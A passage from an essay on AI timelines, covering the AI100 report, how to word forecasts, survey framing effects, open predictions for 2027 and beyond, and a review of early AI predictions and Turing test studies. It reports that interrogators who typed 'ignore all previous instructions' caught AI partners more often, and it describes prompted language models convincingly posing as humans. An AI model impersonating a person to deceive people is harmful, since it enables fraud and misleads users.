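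AI's growing part in AI research has no row in the table, although *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists "AI is building AI" first among the year's themes. The change has been gradual, and most of it has happened inside companies, where outsiders can't check it. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve itself ran on, by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, so it is better evidence that AI was helping to improve itself than that it was already doing so quickly.

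### Stanford's view of the years since 2021

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, commissions a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The third report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which also included Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve takeaways, most of which match at least one row of the timeline.

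| AI100 takeaway, shortened | Matching rows |
|---|---|
| Scaling drove the main advances and is meeting limits | GPT-3, o1-preview |
| AI is transforming creative work, mathematics and software | Claude Code, both 2026 proofs |
| AI is transforming science | AlphaFold 2 |
| Investment is unprecedented in scale and speed | Stargate |
| A few US and Chinese developers dominate | None |
| Cybersecurity has become a major risk | Hugging Face |
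| Military AI is transforming active conflicts | None |
| People can no longer assume recordings are genuine | None |
| AI affects billions of people, who have had little say | ChatGPT |
| Risks that seemed like science fiction are emerging | Hugging Face |
| Governance is fragmented | European Commission's powers |
| The pace is unprecedented and few people predicted it | None |

The panel compares the field with its state in 2021, but two of the matching systems, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, date from 2020. The main technical ingredients of the next few years were already public by the time of the previous AI100 report. After 2021, the number of people using them and the amount companies spent changed most quickly.

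According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the largest models has become too expensive. It expects progress to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. This doesn't imply a slowdown, and METR's time horizons were doubling faster in 2026 than before. PyTorchKR also reports that the cost of running a model to reach a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold each year.

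Constantin also quotes the panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in national economic data or in companies' returns. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. This growth doesn't contradict the panel, because spending on data centres is far larger than revenue. Adding a row now for the start of an investment bust, or for the moment AI became profitable, would be a guess.

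Some of the gaps are trends that have no single date, such as the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the loss of trust in photographs. The best candidate for marking the loss of trust is the 2014 invention of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images while another tries to detect them. These networks pass the Building block rule and would be a sensible addition.

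The chronology has no military row because its rules are faulty. The harm rule covers only outcomes that the operators did not intend, so it excludes a weapon that finds its own target and kills as intended. At least two events are candidates for a military row. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones capable of attacking without an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though it did not establish that the drones had chosen targets themselves or killed anyone. In 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a 2024 test in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, with confirmed casualties. A seventh rule, for the first documented use of an AI system to kill without a human decision, would probably admit the Ukrainian test if a second source confirmed it.

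## Wording predicted milestones so that they can be judged

A forecaster has to settle what a prediction means in advance. A timeline's compiler can fix a vague entry about the past by checking the record, but a vague prediction is harder to fix. By the time it falls due, people have already praised or mocked it, and they tend to pick the reading that suits them.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) developed a research agenda with a panel of forecasting specialists. They adopted the political scientist Allan Dafoe's four conditions for a forecasting target, which should be well defined, easy to evaluate without ambiguity, likely in the near term and informative for decision-makers. They admitted such targets are very hard to write, but thought AI timelines lose value by predicting "abstract, poorly defined notions".

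### From a slogan to a question

"Robots will soon be able to fold laundry" is a typical AI forecast, and almost any outcome could confirm or refute it. It doesn't exclude a robot that a person steers from another room. "Laundry" might mean a stack of identical towels or a heap of shirts and odd socks. The forecast also leaves out how well the robot has to do. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a poll of machine-learning researchers, supplied a threshold by asking about folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". With a system, a task and a threshold, the forecast becomes:

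> A robot working without remote control will fold 50 mixed garments as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee.

A company could still meet this by training its robot for months on the same 50 garments, or by filming fifty attempts and releasing the best one. There is no date yet, and "will" could mean a 60% chance to one reader and 99% to another. The next version adds conditions, a deadline and a probability:

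> It will do this by 31 December 2028, on its first attempt, with garments it has never handled. The probability is 40%.

Someone also has to decide whether it happened. The "median employee" is whoever the organisers choose to time, and a promotional video is poor evidence. The last part of the wording covers the evidence, the judge and what happens if there is nothing to judge:

> At a public test, 20 employees from at least five shops will fold identical piles. Three shop managers who don't know who folded what will mark the results, and the organisers will publish uncut video. A robotics professor with no stake in the outcome, whom the forecaster names today, will give the verdict. If nobody holds such a test in time, the answer is no.

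Forecasters most often forget the final sentence. Contests close and benchmark owners replace old benchmarks with harder ones, so the test may not be held. Answering "no" in that case keeps the verdict clear, but the forecaster is then partly predicting whether anyone will hold the test. Answering "void" avoids that problem, but then the forecaster isn't judged wrong if robots are still so clumsy that nobody wants to test them. Either choice is defensible if the forecaster makes it beforehand.

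Too much detail can disqualify an achievement on a technicality. A robot that folded 45 garments very well on live television would fail this question, so it might be wise to let the judge accept a test that is at least as hard. A single deadline causes a similar problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that someone predicted for 7 July and that happened on 14 July. The forecast was nearly right, but it counts as a miss. Asking for probabilities at several dates reduces the problem, because the forecaster gets some credit for being close.

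### Feasible, or actually done

AI Impacts asked researchers when tasks such as folding laundry would become feasible for AI, not when a robot would do them in a test. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers from 352 researchers on 32 tasks, which ranged from winning at poker to writing a bestseller. Each researcher was asked about four tasks chosen at random.

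Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept this definition when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They asked about 39 tasks, 32 of which came from the 2016 survey with minor edits. The new tasks included installing the electrical wiring in a house. Keeping the old wording, despite its flaws, let them measure how opinions had changed.

The definition rightly tries to separate what AI can do from what people choose to build. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at Othello just by playing against itself. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess and Go this way, and its method would very probably have worked for Othello too. If nobody had tried it, a question about actual Othello programs would have resolved as no, and a forecaster who understood the technology would have scored worse than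 one who guessed that researchers would work on other games.

However, a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, and its feasibility is then hard to prove. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of *Angry Birds*, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, sooner than it would reach almost any other milestone on the list. They gave it even odds by about the middle of 2020. By 2022 no program had done it, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the task was still too hard or whether no large company had tried. In most years an academic team with modest computing resources had won the annual contest, but the organisers also suspected that deep learning was a poor fit for the game. The 2016 forecast was roughly correct if the task was feasible but no large company had tried it, and clearly wrong if the task was still too hard.

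The same paper lists several language tasks that the models of 2022 might have managed, including writing a good history essay and reading a passage aloud like a voice actor. The researchers knew of nobody who had tested the models on these tasks as the survey worded them. Even a successful test shows only that a task was feasible by the date of the test, and it may have been feasible for years before.

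For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues changed the question in their own late 2019 survey to ask when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". They also reworded several of the tasks.

| Task | 2016 wording | 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hit song | Good enough to reach the US Top 40 | Reaches the US Top 40 |
| Novel or story | Good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | A novel that reaches the list |
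| *Angry Birds* | Beats the best players on new levels | Beats them in a named contest |
| Explaining game moves | Feels concise and complete to a layman | Helps a novice to improve |
| Lego sets | Assembled with non-specialised hardware | Assembled with specialised hardware |

Most of these changes make the milestones much easier to judge. Anyone can look up a chart position, but people with different tastes could keep disagreeing about whether a song is "good enough to reach" the chart. However, a song's position also depends on marketing, the chart's rules and whether listeners object to machine-made music, so a forecaster who answers the 2019 question has to predict all of that as well as the technology. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to resolve, but conceded that they could not always have all three.

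The new wording also affects comparisons between the surveys. Doing something in public is harder than being able to do it, so the 2019 dates should have been later if opinions hadn't changed. They were earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, which suggests that researchers had become more optimistic. The Lego task is an exception because its wording changed from non-specialised to specialised hardware, possibly by mistake, which made it easier. Zhang and colleagues still count it among the tasks on which optimism grew.

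### One belief, two dates

Even when a milestone is clearly worded, a survey can ask for its probability in different ways. AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take for a task to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. People with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way. For example, someone who says a task will reach a 50% chance in 10 years should also say that the chance within 10 years is 50%.

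| Task, 2016 survey | Median years to even odds | Median chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Finding the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20% |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 25% |
| Beating the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 8.5 | 10% |
| Simple, readable Python code | 10 | 50% |
| Song indistinguishable from a given artist's new one | 10 | 60% |

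A timeline could therefore cite the same survey to say that the hit song has an even chance of happening by 2026 or that it is fairly unlikely by then.

The song task shows one of the larger gaps. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was exactly 10 years. The other group's median chance at 10 years was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three, averaging 42% across the 15. Some of this variation is probably noise, because as few as 24 people, split between the two groups, considered a task. Still, people who give a probability for a fixed year generally sound more cautious.

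The effect is stronger for the survey's biggest question, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 one group said the chance of HLMI would reach 50% in 40 years, while the other gave it a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023 Grace and colleagues got answers from over 1,700 people, who put a 50% chance 17 years away with one form of the question and 34 years away with the other. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. Perhaps people who have to name a date choose a round number that feels near enough to imagine, but the surveys can't confirm this.

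Changing "tasks" to "occupations" makes an even bigger difference. The combined 2023 forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, but even odds of machines outperforming people in every occupation only by 2116. These answers nearly contradict each other, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better should be able to do every job better too. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had first thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone.

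AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey team had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to learn how they interpreted the questions. The framing effects appeared anyway, and the team kept all versions of the questions in later surveys and reported the differences.

Readers often see only one of the results, though. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for full automation, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Adamczewski proposed pooling the two questions into one headline, a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That range represents the data much better than "experts say 2047", but we can't tell from it which question people understood as intended.

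### Criteria that age

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and get scores for accuracy, has a well-known question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. It dates from around 2020. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the criteria, which require a single unified system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which an annual chatbot contest offered;
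- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

This wording is very good in some ways, because the thresholds are numbers and each test existed when the author chose it. Within a few years, however, each criterion had developed a different problem.

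The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so forecasters have to imagine what performance would have won its silver prize. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the prize was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one where people would actively try to make the system fail. A modern chatbot could also fail at once if its makers had trained it to admit that it is a machine.

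The Winograd test remained usable, but a pass is now weaker evidence of understanding than whoever wrote the Metaculus question probably hoped. The test's designers wanted questions, like the earlier one about the trophy and the case, that a program could not answer from statistics about large collections of text. Cohn, writing for the OECD, notes that statistical methods did far better than the designers had expected. The Metaculus question sensibly allows a comparable dataset as a substitute.

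The SAT criterion became hard to check because its full text requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and an outsider can't count the exams in it. A model might easily score well enough and still not qualify because it was trained on too many exams.

Researchers had little reason to teach a chatbot *Montezuma's Revenge* after specialised programs had explored all 24 rooms by 2018, though those programs used far more than 100 hours of play. A company's lack of interest in the game could therefore delay the resolution of the whole question. When the play-money betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. One trader bet "no" because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. The market's creator dropped the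 four criteria and promised to rely on agreement among industry experts instead. Another trader refused to bet on that basis, saying such experts are biased.

That objection is reasonable, but strict criteria can fail too. A system could satisfy all four and still be useless at most office work, or do most office work and fail on an Atari game. The criteria would have been better with a rule for replacing any test that closed or that researchers abandoned.

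### Expert verdicts and windows of dates

In 2019, Parallel, a small company run by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to provide trustworthy experts. The council was a group of AI researchers who would rule on questions that a public record can't settle. Members were to sign a public pledge, meet about once a quarter, vote on each question and receive a small payment.

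The council could handle counterfactuals such as the Othello case. It could also compare results on two benchmarks if researchers had moved from one to the other. But forecasting a council's verdict means predicting the members' opinions as well as the technology. The plan did not require members to explain their votes, though written reasons would have helped forecasters learn how the council interpreted words like "superhuman".

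Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) describes a shared dictionary of standard definitions, with numbered versions like those of software. A forecaster could ask whether someone would train a superhuman StarCraft program for under $10,000 by 2025, and tag the question with version 1.0.4 of the dictionary. If the editors later improved a definition, the question would keep its original meaning. More forecasters should copy this idea, because the usual meanings of "superhuman" and "AGI" have changed within a few years.

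On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list of predictions that used "no earlier than" dates, "by" dates or both instead of probabilities. For a robot that can get around almost any US home, he put a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Giving each stage its own date makes distinctions that the word "feasible" leaves unclear. He has graded the list himself every year since.

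A single early success refutes a "no earlier than" date, but a prediction that a robot will arrive no earlier than 2030 comes true if it arrives in 2031, in 2090 or never. A list of such dates therefore favours a sceptic unless the dates are late enough to risk being wrong. A "by" date has the opposite bias. Giving both dates is much more informative, as when Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

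### Predictions still open in December 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most urgent of the open forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

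The group defines the milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This is clearer than most definitions, but no company may ever reveal that preference, since a firm could pass that point and keep its staff. The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the summary doesn't specify how long a slowdown would have to last or how many companies it would have to involve. If a few laboratories paused for three months and the milestone came in 2028, both sides could claim to have been right. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast is at least numerical, though the range reflects differences between the group's members.

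State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts, which the report's team will grade in 2027. One, which almost anyone could check, is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of artificial general intelligence and no probability. Its deadline is also unclear, because the team might grade it before the year is over. In 2026 the team graded a prediction about the November elections as "partial" before they had taken place.

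A more useful prediction on the same list is that an autonomous AI team will outperform a human-led team at research on models, given equal time and computing power. Such a contest would also be good evidence about the AI Futures Project's milestone. If the human-led team could use AI tools, the contest would be a harder test than that milestone, which compares AI with people who have none.

A forecast date can also mark the year by which a milestone reaches a given probability, rather than a deadline. In the HLMI forecast that Grace and colleagues reported, the combined chance reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If HLMI came in 2035, the researchers would not simply be wrong, and a judge would need to know how much probability they had put on the years before then.

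The oldest prediction in the table has the most complete rules. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each question a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. Unlike the Metaculus question, the bet doesn't depend on an outside contest that might close, because the bettors' own committee runs the test.

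| Prediction | Date | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | In 2027 | "Likely" | A trial of AI working alone against top researchers without AI, plus a definition of "slowdown" |
| AI able to automate all white-collar work (AI Futures Project) | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Blind comparisons with top experts across a fixed list of jobs |
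| AI team beats human-led model research (State of AI Report) | Graded in 2027 | None | A published contest with equal time and computing power |
| "AGI 2027" (State of AI Report) | 2027 | None | Nothing, until its makers define AGI |
| Turing test (Kurzweil against Kapor) | End of 2029 | None | The bet's own test; Kapor wins if no machine passes |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available (Brooks) | 2030 to 2040 | None | Products on general sale, with an agreed test of dexterity |
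| HLMI (2023 survey) | 2047 | 50% | An expert ruling on whether every task is feasible |

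## Judging the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s

None of the famous early predictions about AI came with judging rules like those of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, and old forecasts rarely do. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined past attempts to predict ten or more years ahead and found that they were often too imprecisely worded to judge. Anyone judging them now has to choose an interpretation, and the fairest one relies on the text as published, without the author's later explanations. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct.

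The table below covers ten of the best-known predictions. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains four of them, which Simon had presented at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains two. The only sceptic on the list is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that digital computers would never manage some kinds of thinking.

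| Prediction | Due | True by then? | True since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significant advance in one summer (Dartmouth proposal) | 1956 | No, or void | Not applicable |
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No | In effect, from 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No | From 1996 or 2026 |
| A computer writes music that critics value (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | Arguable | Arguable |
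| Most psychological theories take the form of programs (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No | No |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | No | No |
| The problem of AI is substantially solved (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997 | No | Arguable |
| A computer fools average questioners 30% of the time (Turing) | About 2000 | Nobody showed it | By 2025 |
| People speak of machines thinking and expect no contradiction (Turing) | 2000 | No | Arguable |
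| Digital computers cannot cope with everyday language or varied patterns (Dreyfus) | None | Not applicable | No |

### One summer at Dartmouth

McCarthy and colleagues predicted a "significant advance" on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. The best candidate for such an advance is the Logic Theorist, but Newell and Simon had designed it before they arrived at the workshop. The prediction was also conditional on a carefully selected group working on the problems together for a summer, and only three people stayed throughout. A strict judge could therefore call the prediction void, but it seems fairer to judge that it failed, because people who organise a project are also predicting that they can get others to attend.

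Armstrong and colleagues are harsher, and write that such plausible predictions have rarely turned out so wrong. They complain that even in 2014 nobody had fully solved the problems on the list, but the proposal promised only an advance on one of the four. Still, McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was "harder than we thought", according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

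The prediction was wrong but fairly reasonable. The organisers were as expert as anyone could be in a field that didn't exist yet, and they were used to tackling complicated problems by building simple models and improving them. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues identify one warning sign in the memory of the IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design. The machine had only 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected intelligence from it had to assume that the brain wastes most of its processing.

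### Four predictions for 1967

The chess prediction made an exception, "unless the rules bar it from competition", but programs were too weak for the exception to matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and in 1967 the best program, MIT's Mac Hack, played like an ordinary amateur. Deep Blue's win came almost thirty years after the deadline.

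The theorem prediction had some early support from Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, praised the program for proving that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles in a way he thought mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof was already credited to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

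The date when a computer first met the prediction depends on which theorems count as "important". EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was 29 years late, and OpenAI's more important unit-distance result was 58 years late. People had posed both questions, so a judge who requires the computer to "discover" the theorem as well as prove it could reject both results.

The prediction about music came closest to coming true. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet in 1956. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to calculate several pieces that ensembles still perform. But Xenakis chose the formulas and turned the numbers into scores, so a critic who admired the music could reasonably have credited him. The prediction sets no minimum for how much of the writing the computer has to do or how many critics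 have to approve.

Simon and Newell worked hard to make their fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, come true. *Allen Newell*, in This Could Be Important, calls their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* highly influential in cognitive psychology. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell spent his last decade on Soar, a program he hoped would grow into a general theory of the mind. Many psychologists started to describe memory and attention as information processing. But psychology also includes theories of personality, child development and mental illness, and very few of those took the form of programs.

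Simon made a broader prediction in the same talk, that machines would be able to handle the full range of problems that people handle "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concluded that the world was still some distance from this. That was fair in April 2020, but OpenAI described GPT-3 the next month, and AI models now handle far more of that range. Because Simon's prediction had no deadline, it cannot be conclusively judged false.

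### Any work a man can do

The most quoted early AI forecast is Simon's, that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, although people often date it to a 1965 book. The earlier date moves its deadline from 1985 to 1980, but the forecast had not come true by either year.

Muehlhauser thinks the quotation is less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep many jobs through comparative advantage, the economic principle of giving each worker the tasks where they lag least behind the others. If a machine is ten times as fast as a person at bookkeeping and twice as fast at digging, it may make sense to leave the digging to the person. Because the principle works even when the machine is better at everything, the context softens Simon's prediction about jobs but not his claim about machines' abilities.

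Simon's guess about which jobs would remain has held up much better. He listed work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and services where people meet face to face. Robots still do much of that work poorly, while AI models write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing except play chess. The claim is much more defensible today, at least for intellectual work that people do on a computer, but about sixty years have passed, which is two generations.

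A more extreme prediction often credited to Minsky should probably not count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a corridor, could explore the moon for months. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it's hard to know what he believed in 1970.

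### What Turing predicted

Turing's test started as a party game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people use now, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

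Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) would play the game well enough that ordinary interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore have to fool them at least 30% of the time.

Turing offered the 30% figure as a forecast of how far machines would have got by about 2000, though many people treat it as the pass mark. His test was whether interrogators went wrong as often with a machine in the game as they did with the man and the woman. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing, asked about a contest with no questions barred, said a machine would need "at least 100 years" to have any chance. He therefore expected modest success by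 about 2000 and full success no earlier than 2052.

Turing also predicted that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This had certainly not happened by 2000. Today people casually say that a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for its answer, but anyone who means it literally may still be contradicted.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations, it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human.

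Critics complained that the Goostman character excused the program's mistakes, because nobody expects a child writing in a foreign language to know much or to write well. The objection is weaker than it seems, since Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to appear human. IEEE Spectrum agrees that such a disguise is allowed but denies that Goostman passed.

A more serious problem is that the organisers used the 30% from Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Thirty judges are also too few to establish that Goostman beat 30%, because with 10 successes its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The result is weak evidence that Turing's forecast had come true by 2014, and no evidence that a machine could do as well as a person.

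### GPT-4.5 against real people

Large language models did much better. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which each interrogator talked to a single partner and guessed whether it was human. With the best instructions, GPT-4 convinced people in 49.7% of games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) repeated the test under controlled conditions, and GPT-4 convinced people 54% of the time. It still fell well short of real people, who convinced interrogators 66% of the time in the first study and 67% in the second.

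The version with two partners is usually harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators had caught older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this version with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It worked as follows:

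1. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had five minutes.
2. The software delayed the AI's messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing.
3. The interrogator chose which partner was human and gave a reason.
4. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human partner.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. Some models got brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news and facts about the study. Others also got the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the AI as the human.

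| System | Prolific | Students | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Four of the six systems met Turing's 30% threshold overall, so his forecast came true about 25 years late at most. He was also too optimistic about storage. Even at eight bits each, Llama 3.1's 405 billion adjustable numbers take up more than 3,000 times his 10^9 bits. A smaller model might have met the threshold, but this study didn't include one.

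The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed the full test is strong for the conditions used. Interrogators rejected ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, most of the time, whereas random guessing would have given every system a score of about 50%. Llama's result is less convincing, because a score of 45% in 108 games with students is compatible with either equal performance or a modest human advantage.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation should score 50%, so they evidently could perceive a difference between the model and real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

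People who dismiss the result usually attribute it to the persona. The same model scored 36% without it, and very short replies give an interrogator little evidence to judge. Jones and Bergen answer that the model still had to seem more human than a real person in the other window, which takes more than avoiding obvious mistakes. They also point out that developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions. Both points are reasonable, and they are supported by the fact that Turing allowed the machine to use tricks.

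The way people played is a bigger limitation. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Those who typed something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate, but few tried either tactic. It's unclear whether experience would help. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models and had played more games did better, but the 2025 study found no consistent benefit from knowledge. Nobody in the 2025 study played for high stakes or had two hours to ask questions, so it doesn't settle the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

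ELIZA's 23% casts doubt on the 30% threshold because it suggests that a slightly better script could have met Turing's forecast by 2000 in a good test. However, some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a modern AI, and nobody would have reasoned like that in 2000.

Few interrogators asked about chess or arithmetic, the kinds of questions Turing had imagined. They judged mostly by style and personality, and a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the best clues that it was a real person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is only one part of this. Ball adds in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* that people have turned Turing's playful paper into a serious benchmark. A timeline can include the 2025 result as a milestone in imitation, which matters for fraud and online deception,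 without treating it as the date machines became intelligent.

### Dreyfus by the same standard

Dreyfus was right about the state of AI in 1965. He described a pattern of quick early success followed by unexpected trouble in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. The following year, the official committee on machine translation reached much the same conclusion about that field.

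Dreyfus's explanation was that people don't check every fact that might matter. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but would also notice if the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner. There is no end to such facts, so a program that checked them all would never finish, and one that checked only a few would sometimes miss the one that mattered. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention, which he thought no digital computer could do.

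He therefore sorted mental work into four areas. Digital computers could manage rote association, such as using a mechanical dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as checkers. They could make only limited progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go. For the last area, which included riddles, translation that depends on context, and recognising varied or distorted patterns, his table lists the suitable kinds of program as "None".

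These are predictions about what can't happen, so a single success refutes each one. LeCun's network read handwritten postcodes on digital hardware in 1989, and programs had mastered chess and Go by 2017. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, found that neural networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four fields except problem solving, and the proofs of 2026 make that exception hard to defend.

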